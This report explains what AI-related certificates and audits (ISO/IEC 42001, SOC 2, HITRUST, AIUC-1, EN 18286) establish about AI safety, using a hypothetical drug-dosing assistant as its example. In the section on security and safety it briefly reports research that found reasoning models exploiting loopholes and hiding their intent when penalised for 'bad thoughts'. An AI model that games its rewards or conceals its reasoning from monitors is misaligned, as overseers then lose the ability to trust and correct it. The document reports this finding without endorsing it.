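# What Security and Management Certificates Show About the Safety of AI Systems

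## How an AI certificate is issued

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly hold certificates from outside auditors. The best known AI-specific certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI work that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold it for some part of their work, and the think tank CEPA calls it "AI's first global trust mark". Companies usually display its badge on the same web page as badges for older information security certificates.

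Much of the demand for certificates comes from corporate customers, who send their suppliers questionnaires about AI risk. A certificate is a standard way to answer them. Sigman (2025), who works at the audit firm Schellman, says in *ISO 42001* that Microsoft requires the certificate of some suppliers with high-risk AI uses. A buyer who sees the certificate may well conclude that the AI is safe, but whether that follows depends on what the auditor examined.

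### Security and safety

Most of the certificates concern security, which people easily confuse with safety. Security means keeping attackers out of the servers, the customers' data and the model itself. Safety means that the system's actions do not cause harm.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to suggest drug doses. The supplier encrypts the data, admits only named staff and logs every visit, and no intruder has ever got through. The system is secure, but it is unsafe because the assistant sometimes mixes up milligrams and micrograms and suggests a dose a thousand times too high. Another supplier's assistant gets the doses right and declines to answer when it lacks the patient's weight. Its answers are safe, but it runs on a server that still has the factory password, so anybody can read the patients' files. An intruder who can alter this assistant can also make it dangerous, so safety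 depends partly on security, but securing a system is not enough to make it safe.

OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, where business customers get audit documents, lists a pointer to OpenAI's own research among its notices of new security reports. The research found that advanced reasoning models "exploit loopholes when given the chance", and that penalising their "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and made the models hide their intent. A company can have first-rate access controls and still run a model that behaves this way.

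### Four arrangements that people call certification

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI activities. ISO/IEC 27001 is the equivalent standard for information security, and ISO 9001 for quality. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that an organisation's management system meets the standard's requirements within a stated scope. The American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not certify products or services". *Navigating AI Governance and Assurance*, a white paper by the certifier DNV, likewise places ISO/IEC 42001 in a "pyramid of assurance" as a tool for governing processes.

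Product certification applies to a specific, named product on sale. Texas certifies cloud services this way, and TX-RAMP's *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) covers Claude for Enterprise, a business version of Anthropic's assistant. Its service description includes sign-on, user permissions, audit logs and data retention. Because TX-RAMP is a security programme, even a certificate for the product itself need not address how the model behaves.

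A SOC 2 report is an attestation report, in which a firm of certified public accountants gives a written opinion on a company's controls. A control is a specific safeguard or practice, such as restricting who can change a model. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period. The latest Type II report that OpenAI offers its customers covers July 2025 to June 2026, and the one before it covered only the first half of 2025. Both include every category except processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. SOC 2 has no requirements specific to AI governance, as Sigman points out, though a company can add its own AI controls to the examination.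 Unlike a certificate, a Type II report describes the accountants' tests and any exceptions they found, so a customer who obtains it can learn much more than whether the company passed.

Self-assessment requires no outsider. The main American framework for AI, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary and has no official certificate. A company can still pay for an outside opinion on how its practices compare with the framework. Google Cloud did this with the security firm Coalfire, which judged its AI governance "mature". Labels for self-assessments can mislead. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* lists "CSA Star Level 1" among the company's accreditations and describes its products as "evaluated by" a registry of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, but the badge at the foot of the list is marked "Self-Assessment".

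### One certification from start to finish

Suppose the firm behind the dosing assistant wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It first decides the scope, which is the set of products, sites and activities the certificate will cover. The firm could include the assistant and the team that runs it but leave out a research group training the next model. The scope is then written on the certificate. For example, a quality management certificate that EY CertifyPoint (2026) issued to Google Cloud has a separate scoping page at the back, valid only together with the certificate's number.

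Next the firm assesses its risks. It writes down what could go wrong, including the effects on patients and other people outside the company, and decides what to do about each item. ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control catalogue, a list of 38 controls under nine objectives, on subjects such as impact assessment, data and the life cycle of an AI system. The firm goes through the catalogue and draws up its Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it applies, those it leaves out, and why. The firm has real latitude in choosing controls. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, an explanation for customers, notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". The Statement matters because some certificates refer to it by date. A health-data certificate that EY CertifyPoint (2025) issued to Google covers only the requirements in a Statement of 17 February 2025.

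The firm then has to run the management system for a while. It trains staff, keeps records, audits itself and has its managers review the results. After that, it brings in a certification body, a private company that audits firms against standards.

The outside audit has two stages. Sigman says stage 1 typically takes a day or two and stage 2 takes one to three weeks, depending on its scope. In stage 1, the auditor reads the policies and other documents and judges whether the firm is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff, watches processes and collects evidence to check whether the firm does what the documents describe. The auditor cannot read everything, so they sample. If the firm updated its assistant sixty times last year, the auditor might pick ten updates and ask for the approval and the test record of each.

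The audit produces compliance evidence, which consists of documents, records and interviews showing that a required process exists and that people follow it. For the dosing assistant, the auditor would check that somebody tested the doses, recorded the results and acted on failures. The procedure does not require the auditor to enter a prescription and check the answer. Doing so would produce behavioural evidence, which comes from observing the AI system itself.

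Suppose two of the ten updates went out without the approval the firm's own policy requires. The auditor records a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for management system certifiers, separates major nonconformities from minor ones. The firm must correct a major one, and the certifier must verify the correction before issuing a certificate. For a minor one, the certifier only has to accept the firm's plan to correct it. Someone who was not on the audit team then makes the final decision to issue the certificate.

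The certificate lasts three years. Every twelve months, the auditors return for a surveillance audit, a shorter review that focuses on how the management system operates and improves and checks only a sample of the controls. A full recertification audit then restarts the cycle. Because the certificate covers the management system, a new model released between visits would normally fall under it without its own audit.

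Companies publicize their yearly surveillance audits. Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* reported no findings at AWS in November 2025. Microsoft called the March 2026 audit of its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, a "recertification". According to Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit*, a note for Microsoft's customers, it was a surveillance audit with no nonconformities and no suggested improvements. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*, Microsoft describes recertification as an "annual proof point", but recertification takes place every three years. A clean surveillance audit shows that auditors found no problems in the sample they took during a short visit, which is weaker evidence than a clean full audit.

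The audited firm pays the certification body under a contract. Google Cloud's quality certificate, for example, refers to a "certification agreement dated May 19, 2026", under which EY CertifyPoint carries out the surveillance audits. The certification body in turn pays the organisation that approves it. One such organisation, the American board ANAB, charges according to a published fee schedule. A customer that relies on the certificate, such as a hospital, pays neither of them directly. Economists have tested how this arrangement affects auditors' reports in other industries.

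### Who approves the auditor

ISO writes the standard jointly with the IEC but does not inspect companies or award certificates. Certification bodies such as Schellman, DNV and BSI (the British Standards Institution) do the auditing, and accreditation bodies oversee them. The relevant accreditation bodies for AI so far are ANAB and the International Accreditation Service (IAS) in the United States, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), and the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA) in the Netherlands.

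To accredit a certifier, an accreditation body reviews the certifier's procedures, methods and staff competence, and watches it carry out a real audit. It repeats this assessment every year. UKAS piloted its AI scheme by assessing a first group of seven certifiers and a second group of twelve, witnessing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India.

A certifier can issue certificates without accreditation, however. Sigman recalls an organisation that claimed to be the first in the world certified to ISO/IEC 42001 before the standard's final draft was released. Customers judging a certificate should therefore look for the name of the accreditation body as well as the certifier's.

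Secondary accounts disagree about when accreditation for the AI standard began. ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, a month after the standard appeared. Corporate Compliance Insights reported that Schellman was the first certifier ANAB accredited, by early October 2024. BSI certified KPMG Australia that November and announced its own first accreditation, apparently the Dutch one, in December. The confusion is mostly about BSI's British accreditation, from UKAS. BSI (2025) announced it on 17 November 2025, so CEPA's date of January 2026 cannot be right. A trade body's report, BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026), came out on 27 January, and UKAS's notice confirming the accreditation is undated. BSI's phrase "first certification body in the world accredited by" UKAS is easy to misread as a claim to be the first accredited by anyone,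 but Schellman had held ANAB's accreditation for more than a year. In March 2026 BSI (2026) added ANAB's accreditation to its British and Dutch ones.

For the first year and a half, accreditation bodies had only the general rules of ISO/IEC 17021-1, which apply equally to certifiers of quality, environmental and security management and do not specify what an AI auditor should know. Meanwhile, a market for AI assurance had grown. *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst 'wild west' of unchecked providers*, in National Technology News, reported BSI's estimate that hundreds of British firms were offering such services. Many of the offers came from AI developers themselves, and qualified auditors were scarce.

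ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, fills that gap. It supplements the general rules with requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). According to its contents list, about five of its 31 pages deal with the competence and use of auditors, including specific technical knowledge and how to demonstrate it. Nearly half the document covers audit time, with a binding annex on how long an audit must last, followed by worked examples. Shorter passages cover conflicts of interest, remote audits, access to the client's documents and the wording of certificates. According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the standard sets specific competence criteria because the market is new.

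ANAB now lists the new standard, ISO/IEC 42006, among its requirements, according to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001*. AWS, Google Cloud and Anthropic got their first certificates before the standard existed, so their original auditors worked without AI-specific rules, though later audits should come under them. Auditors still assess the management system. ISO says certifiers can also build ISO/IEC 42006 into wider schemes for AI products, under a separate standard for product certification.

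### What the leading developers hold

As of late 2026, OpenAI holds several credentials with different scopes. Its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for information security and ISO/IEC 27701 certificate for privacy cover its programming interface (API), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. Its SOC 2 Type II report covers the API and the business versions of ChatGPT, and its payment-card credential covers the parts of ChatGPT that process payments. Its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for AI management is broader than any of these and covers both consumer and business products. The free version of ChatGPT is therefore within the scope of the AI management certificate but, by OpenAI's own description, outside that of the security certificates. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a product-by-product table from July, does not list ISO/IEC 42001.

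Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 Type I and Type II reports for its commercial products, and it refers users of its consumer plans to a separate page. When it received the AI certificate, Anthropic (2025) presented it as independent validation of a framework that includes "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". The quoted phrase fairly describes a process the auditor would expect to find, but it is not the auditor's verdict on the models' behaviour. Elsewhere, Anthropic's list of safeguards includes pre-deployment testing of models and external certifications, the work of its compliance team, as separate items.

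Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked up both companies' AI certificates in the international register of accredited certifications. Schellman issued both under ANAB's accreditation, and both cover the development of the models as well as the products. The other large companies mostly describe the scope of their certificates as a list of services.

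| Company | Scope of the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude models, their deployments, and the research and development that supports them | Bodkin and colleagues |
| OpenAI | Development and deployment of its models and products | Bodkin and colleagues |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Google Cloud |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models, Security Copilot and, under a separate certificate, Microsoft 365 Copilot with Copilot Chat | Microsoft's product pages |
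| AWS | Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe (as first certified) | Patil |
| IBM | The management system for the Granite open models | IBM's announcement |

Google's first certificate dates from December 2024, when Manfra (2024) announced it in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*. The company's current list names a cloud platform, an office suite and an app, but not Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops the Gemini models. IBM's certificate relates more directly to its models. *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, by Gauthier and Leist, links it to the Granite family by name.

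The audit firm Mastermind issued Microsoft's certificates under accreditation from IAS. Microsoft includes OpenAI's models, as sold through its Azure cloud, in the first certificate. The same model can therefore reach a customer under two certificates from different auditors, one issued to OpenAI, which trained it, and one to Microsoft, which hosts it. Microsoft describes regular outside audits for its office assistant.

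Anyone can look up the scopes of the Anthropic and OpenAI certificates in the register. But Bodkin and colleagues found that the companies' Statements of Applicability (Anthropic's version 1.4 of July 2025 and OpenAI's version 1.1 of November 2025) are not public, so an outsider cannot see which of the 38 controls either company left out, or why.

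## What the schemes require and what they leave out

Outsiders rarely see a company's Statement of Applicability, but they can read the control catalogue behind it. ISO sells its standard to anyone, and two newer schemes, the HITRUST AI Security Certification and AIUC-1, publish their requirements online. The catalogue sets an upper limit on what a certificate can show, because auditors have no duty to examine anything it leaves out. It does not show how carefully a particular auditor worked.

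### ISO/IEC 42001

Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 bind every certified organisation, while Annex A lists 38 controls that an organisation can adopt, or leave out if it gives reasons. In both parts, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, and only a missed requirement counts as a nonconformity.

Clause 4 requires the organisation to identify its circumstances and the people with a stake in its AI, and to set the scope of the management system. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy and for assigning roles. Clause 6, on planning, contains much of the AI-specific content. The organisation must assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them, justify its choice of controls, set measurable objectives, and set up a process for assessing how its systems affect people and society. Clause 7 covers staff, skills and paperwork. Clause 8 requires the organisation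 to carry out the planned assessments and repeat them at intervals or after big changes. Clause 9 requires measurement, internal audits and management reviews, and clause 10 requires the organisation to correct problems.

Adrian Saxton's *ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) breaks the standard into 65 items and maps it onto another control framework. Subtracting the 38 controls leaves 27 items that no organisation can drop.

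Nine of the 38 controls cover the life cycle of an AI system, including design, testing, deployment, and event logs. Resources and data have five each. Impact assessment and information for outsiders have four each, and AI policy, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers have three each. The last two cover roles and a channel for reporting concerns.

The control closest to a model's behaviour is the one on verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose. The organisation must define and document its checks and specify criteria for using them. It therefore has to do some testing, but it chooses the tests and the pass mark. The firm with the dosing assistant could require 99.99% of doses to be correct, or 95%. An auditor might object that 95% is too low given the firm's own risk assessment, but the standard sets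 no minimum. This is reasonable, because the same standard applies to dosing assistants, photo filters and software that ranks job applicants, and no single error rate would suit them all.

According to CEPA, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate, that nobody can misuse Claude, or that Gemini is free from bias.

### The HITRUST AI Security Certification

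The American certification organisation HITRUST designed its AI scheme around security. According to its specification, the scheme is meant to let organisations show that they "sufficiently mitigate cybersecurity threats" to the AI they have deployed.

HITRUST certifies only deployed systems and "does not certify 'built but not installed' software". A laboratory that trains a model and only hands it to others cannot get the certificate for it, but a company that runs the model as a service can. A company that only uses somebody else's chatbot cannot apply either. HITRUST gives the example of a job board whose staff upload résumés to a chatbot by hand. The job board has an AI-enabled process but no AI system of its own. A software vendor that connects its product to OpenAI's GPT-4o can apply, even if it never trained or adjusted the model.

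The number of requirements depends on the system. A rule-based system must meet 27, a predictive model at least 36 and a generative model at least 41. The count rises to a maximum of 44 if the company used confidential data or keeps the model secret. HITRUST lists prescription dosing calculators among its rule-based examples, so a calculator written as if-then rules would have to meet 27 requirements. A generative dosing assistant that looks up information in patient records would have to meet all 44.

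These are in addition to an ordinary security assessment, which has 44 requirements at HITRUST's entry level and 182 at the next. The specification does not allow a stand-alone AI assessment, but HITRUST's newer promotional page, *Robust AI System Security Assurance*, offers one, so a buyer should check whether a supplier's AI assessment was stand-alone or part of a security assessment.

HITRUST wrote the requirements to address 13 threats. Most are attacks, such as prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that the model will read), poisoning the training data, or stealing the model. Four are specific to language models, including confabulation, in which a model makes things up. Confabulation would include a made-up drug dose, so the scheme covers a small part of safety. But HITRUST lists "AI safety (i.e., ensuring the AI system does not harm individuals)" among the risks outside the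 certification, alongside ethics and privacy.

Three provisions in the specification weaken the link between the certificate and the system in front of the customer:

- A company can inherit results from its AI supplier's assessment. Of the 44 requirements, 21 are partly inheritable and four fully, provided the supplier takes part in the inheritance programme.
- A company can fall short on some requirements and still pass. HITRUST calls this an "allowance for control deficiencies".
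- The assessors may be new to AI. HITRUST's working group of assessors recommends experience with AI assessments, but suggests that a team without it consider filing a letter that describes how it made up the gap, for example with training before the job.

Two companies with the same certificate can have met different requirements, for understandable reasons. Inheritance spares a small vendor from auditing a large cloud provider, and nearly everyone who assesses AI is fairly new to it.

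### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as issuing a refund or running code. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. The security executive Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC presents it as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The society domain covers larger-scale misuse, such as cyberattacks and threats to national security.

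Under the scheme, an accredited audit firm checks the vendor's policies, processes and operational controls, and AIUC tests the agent by attacking it. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) describes the process, which takes most organisations four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps, helps the vendor close them, and then tests for problems such as prompt injection, data leakage, unsafe tool calls and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). The audit comes last. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits.

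The Cloud Security Alliance, the industry body behind the self-assessment badge that OpenAI displays, runs a programme called STAR for AI. The programme's catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix, is far longer than the other three, with 243 controls in 18 domains. At the first level, a company answers a questionnaire about itself. The second level builds on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

### What satisfies the auditor

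The length of a catalogue is a poor guide to how much it reveals about an AI system. A better guide is what the auditor accepts as proof that the company meets a control. There are roughly four possibilities:

- A document exists. The auditor reads it and checks the contents.
- Somebody followed a process. The auditor looks at records, such as approvals and test reports, usually for a sample of cases.
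- A safeguard works. Somebody tries to get past it and fails.
- The model's behaviour meets a threshold. Somebody measures how often the system does the wrong thing and compares the rate with a limit.

For the dosing assistant, these might be a written policy on testing doses, records showing that staff tested each update, a filter that catches a thousandfold overdose when a tester provokes one, and an error rate below one in 100,000 prescriptions. The hospital cares most about the error rate, which could be high even if the firm had an excellent policy and complete records.

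The schemes do not sort their controls this way, and some controls fit two rows, but real examples of most kinds are easy to find.

| What satisfies the auditor | ISO/IEC 42001 | HITRUST AI Security | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document exists | AI policy; list of the data, tools and computers behind each system | Threat register; written policies that explicitly include AI | Customer policies on ownership and deletion of outputs |
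| Somebody followed a process | Impact assessments; internal audits | Threat modelling at least every six months; checks on AI suppliers | Formal approvals; checks on vendors; human review of flagged outputs |
| A safeguard works | Only where the company's own plans call for a test | Encryption, access limits, input and output filters (the assessor looks mainly for evidence that they are in place) | Defences against prompt injection and unauthorised tool calls |
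| Behaviour meets a threshold | The company's own criteria for releasing a system | None | Tests for hallucinations and harmful outputs, with an unclear pass mark |

The AIUC-1 examples come from Schellman and from guides by two other companies. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists the data controls, including the customer policies. ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1* lists third-party adversarial testing as a security requirement.

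HITRUST's assessors score a safeguard requirement at several levels. At the "implemented" level, they examine evidence that the safeguard is in place and test a sample where possible. They consider how well it works mainly at a later level, "measured", where they look for tests "completed by the organization". Assessors can therefore confirm that an output filter exists and that the company has tested it, without ever trying to get a forbidden answer past it themselves.

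AIUC-1 is the only one of the three schemes in which an outsider routinely tests the AI system, but the testing does not cover every requirement equally. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the safety and society domains, because these contain judgment-based categories "where documentation alone can satisfy the requirement". Schellman describes the safety domain as third-party testing, monitoring and human review of harmful outputs. Both can be right, since each domain contains several controls, but a buyer who sees "safety" on a certificate probably would not realize that documentation alone may have satisfied part of it.

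No scheme in the table sets a public limit on how often a model may cause harm. Where a numerical limit exists, the company has usually chosen it.

### What happens after a bad red-teaming result

Red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail, tends to reassure buyers. One HITRUST requirement is that an organisation carry out "security assessments (e.g., AI red teaming, penetration testing)" that consider threats specific to AI. It must do this before deploying a new model, before deploying new or significantly modified infrastructure, and at least once a year. It must also take appropriate measures "deemed necessary based on the results". The requirement doesn't specify who decides which measures are necessary, so presumably the organisation does. Red-teaming is only an example, so a penetration test (a simulated break-in) could serve instead if it covered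 the AI-specific threats.

Suppose the dosing firm's red team tries 200 times to make the assistant reveal another patient's records and succeeds 40 times, which is a very bad result. The HITRUST assessor reads the firm's testing policy and written procedure, then picks a sample of security reports. The assessor compares their dates with those of model releases and checks that the firm acted on the findings. The firm produces the red team's report, a work order for a new output filter, and a note in which its head of security accepts the remaining risk.

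The firm could well pass under the requirement as worded, because it tested on time and treated the risk. The assessor could still decide that the filter was not an "appropriate" response, so a weak fix is risky, but the 40 successful attacks do not themselves count against the firm. Unless a new model or a significant infrastructure change triggers another round of testing, the firm does not have to repeat the attack once the filter is in place, and the next test might be a year away.

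A firm that skipped the test would be worse off than one that ran it and did badly. This makes sense in one respect, because punishing bad results would encourage companies to test less rigorously. But because of the allowance for deficiencies, a firm that skipped the test could still be certified.

The red team in this example targeted patient records because the requirement concerns security. Trying to provoke wrong doses would be safety work, and the firm could meet the requirement without it, except perhaps where the firm treats confabulation as a relevant threat.

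ISO/IEC 42001 has no control that mentions red-teaming, but a firm may choose it as one of its own checks. The auditor would then ask for the plan, the criteria, the results and the decision that followed. The firm would have a nonconformity to correct if it released a system in breach of its own criteria, but not merely because the results were poor. A firm with lax criteria is therefore less likely to have a nonconformity than a firm with strict ones.

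A bad test result has more effect under AIUC-1, where it should delay the certificate until the vendor acts on it. AIUC runs the attacks itself, and Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* describes a stage in which vulnerabilities "are identified and mitigated" before the final report and the certificate. It is harder to tell how much the vendor has to do. Cutting successful attacks from 40 in 200 to 10 in 200 would mitigate the problem, but Schellman's account of the testing gives no threshold for passing. The vendor does receive an audit report with the evaluation results, which would be much more informative to a customer than the certificate.

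The quarterly retests are useful because agents change quickly, and neither of the other schemes has them. But Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A customer has to ask the vendor for the latest retest.

### Who stands behind AIUC-1

Because so much depends on AIUC's tests, it matters who AIUC is and what it gains from a pass. Zeltser examines this by asking three questions about the scheme's structure.

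Zeltser first points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so vendors decide what counts as one. They also choose which of their agents to submit, with which tools and data and in what setting. A vendor with five agents could certify only the least risky one. He advises buyers to find out which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and to distrust a scope described only as "the agent".

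Zeltser also notes that vendors choose their audit firms, and the firms compete for repeat business. He says promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports, and he sees no reason why AIUC-1 would escape the same pressure.

Zeltser regards AIUC's own incentives as the most serious problem. AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificate makes available. ISO/IEC 42001 has separate accreditation bodies above its certifiers, and the accountants' institute governs SOC 2, but AIUC-1 rests on AIUC's own authority. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser also compares it to that of the credit rating agencies, whose customers were the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed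 to the 2008 financial crisis.

AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives the company a reason to test strictly, because it pays when a certified agent causes losses. This is a serious argument, since ordinary certifiers have no such stake in the outcome. Its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself and which harms its policies cover. An insurer has good reason to care about a refund agent that gives away a client's money, but less reason to care about harm to people who will never make a claim.

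According to Schellman, AIUC both tests vendors and helps them fix their gaps beforehand. ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets the general rules for management system certifiers, forbids them to consult on systems they certify, so that they do not assess their own work. Schellman says it takes no part in the consulting and acts only as assessor. Sensiba, another audit firm, describes organisations working with an accredited auditor "throughout the certification process" to gather evidence and identify gaps, which sounds like less separation between the two roles.

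Zeltser tells buyers to treat an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that somebody tested agent-specific controls, and to check whether the vendor also holds ISO/IEC 42001. He thinks new certifications earn credibility over several cycles of scrutiny, and AIUC-1 has only just started.

### What promoters claim

HITRUST claims more in its marketing than in its specification. Its promotional page compares its scheme with ISO/IEC 42001 as follows: "Governance shows intent; HITRUST proves AI systems are secure in practice." This is unfair to ISO/IEC 42001, whose auditors look for evidence that a company carries out its processes. It also overstates what HITRUST certification proves. In its own specification, HITRUST advises readers to aim for "risk management, not absolute security", and a company can pass with some requirements unmet. HITRUST also cites a low breach rate among certified environments,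 but that is evidence about security breaches, not about errors such as wrong doses.

BSI, which carries out audits for AIUC-1, says the certification helps organisations demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". BSI itself audits governance, policies, processes and operational controls, so the evidence that an agent is safe enough would have to come mainly from AIUC's tests. The word "enough" also implies that somebody has set a safety standard.

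Schellman, which sells audits for both AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001, recommends pursuing them together on the same page where it promises "no upselling or conflicts of interest clouding conclusions". The recommendation may still be good. Zeltser also advises buyers to look for both, and he is not selling either audit there.

### The European standard and the presumption of conformity

All the schemes so far are voluntary. In the European Union, a standard can also carry legal weight. Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to have a quality management system. In July 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, which sets out what the quality management system must contain. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard in support of the Act.

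Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft, that "quality" here means compliance with the whole Act, which is a product safety law. A company that follows EN 18286 organises itself to obey that law, whereas one that follows an ordinary quality standard is mostly trying to satisfy its customers.

The legal weight comes from a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, a set of questions and answers on standards for the Act, the presumption applies when a provider complies with a harmonised standard that the Commission has referenced in the EU's Official Journal. A harmonised standard is one that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If the presumption applies, the dosing firm does not have to persuade a regulator that its quality management system meets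 Article 17, because the regulator has to show that it doesn't. The presumption comes from complying with the standard, not from holding a certificate, and a regulator with good evidence can still overturn it.

The Commission has recognised EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the Commission announced the recognition on 19 October.

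Several descriptions from the summer are therefore out of date. A slide in BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), held on 21 July, described the standard as "not yet cited" in the Official Journal, which was correct at the time. Two days later, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) advertised the standard as "providing presumption of conformity", nearly three months before it did so.

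The presumption covers only what the standard covers. EN 18286 deals with quality management, one of ten areas in which the Commission asked for standards. The others include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so a provider that follows EN 18286 gets no presumption that its system is accurate. The Act's own testing rules also leave much to the provider. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds that are defined in advance and suited to the system's purpose, but it contains no figures. The dosing firm would again choose its own error rate, although this time a regulator could challenge the choice.

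ISO/IEC 42001 confers no presumption of conformity with the Act, because the Commission has not referenced it in the Official Journal as a harmonised standard. The Commission also says the standard's "goals and definitions are not aligned" with the quality management system that the Act requires, which is why it asked for a new standard.

ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include losing a customer or missing a deadline, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A company could manage the first kind of risk well and pay too little attention to the second. In its webinar, BSI also compared Article 17 with the existing standards item by item. It found nothing in ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 42001 that matched the first item, a strategy for complying with the law.

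The joint committee that drafts these standards includes experts from industry, society and academia. Commission officials attend but do not draft. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the work more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

For now the presumption has little practical effect, because the EU has postponed some of the most demanding duties for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028. CEPA expects companies to adopt both standards in the meantime, ISO/IEC 42001 for customers around the world and EN 18286 for European regulators. Large companies can afford both, but CEPA warns that small vendors may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors.

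## What can logically be inferred from a certificate

A hospital that buys the dosing assistant wants to know whether the assistant will give patients wrong doses. Inferring this from the auditor's records and interviews takes several steps, and each relies on an assumption that the auditor may not have checked.

The conclusion has to be precise. According to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a claim of dependability is useful only if it is explicit. "The assistant is safe" is too vague to check. A proper safety claim names a harm, the level of risk and the conditions, such as "On adult wards, fewer than one in 100,000 of the assistant's suggestions is a dangerous overdose."

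### From the record to the model

| What somebody knows | What they conclude | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor saw records of dose tests | Staff ran those tests | The records are true |
| Staff tested the updates in the sample | Staff tested every update | The sample is representative |
| Staff tested every update | Staff catch and fix wrong doses | The process works |
| Staff catch and fix the errors they look for | They would catch the error that harms this patient | The process covers this harm |
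| The model they tested gives safe doses | The hospital's assistant gives safe doses | The model in use is the one covered |

An auditor can check whether a record is true by comparing it with the computer logs from the same day, though a careful fraud would be harder to catch. An auditor who checks only a sample of records can also miss skipped tests. Suppose staff skipped the dose tests on six of last year's sixty updates. An auditor who picks ten updates at random has about a 32% chance of picking none of those six and finding nothing wrong.

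It is harder to establish whether the process works. Staff can run every test on schedule and still miss errors because the prescribed tests are too easy. The supplier might point to its track record. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how much confidence a track record justifies. If someone starts with no opinion about a development method, and all *n* of its products so far have met their reliability target, the probability that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. They considered even this estimate optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones. A new AI model can differ a great deal from its predecessor.

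A process can also work well but not address the harm in question. The supplier's tests might cover adults but not newborns, and HITRUST's scheme excludes harm to individuals.

Finally, the model may have changed since the audit, or the hospital may run it with different settings. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same prompt many times at two settings of "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

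If each of the five assumptions has a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The other 41% is the chance that at least one assumption fails and the auditor's evidence doesn't support the hospital's conclusion. The assistant might still be safe in that case, so 41% is not the chance that it is dangerous.

### How far a pass should change a buyer's mind

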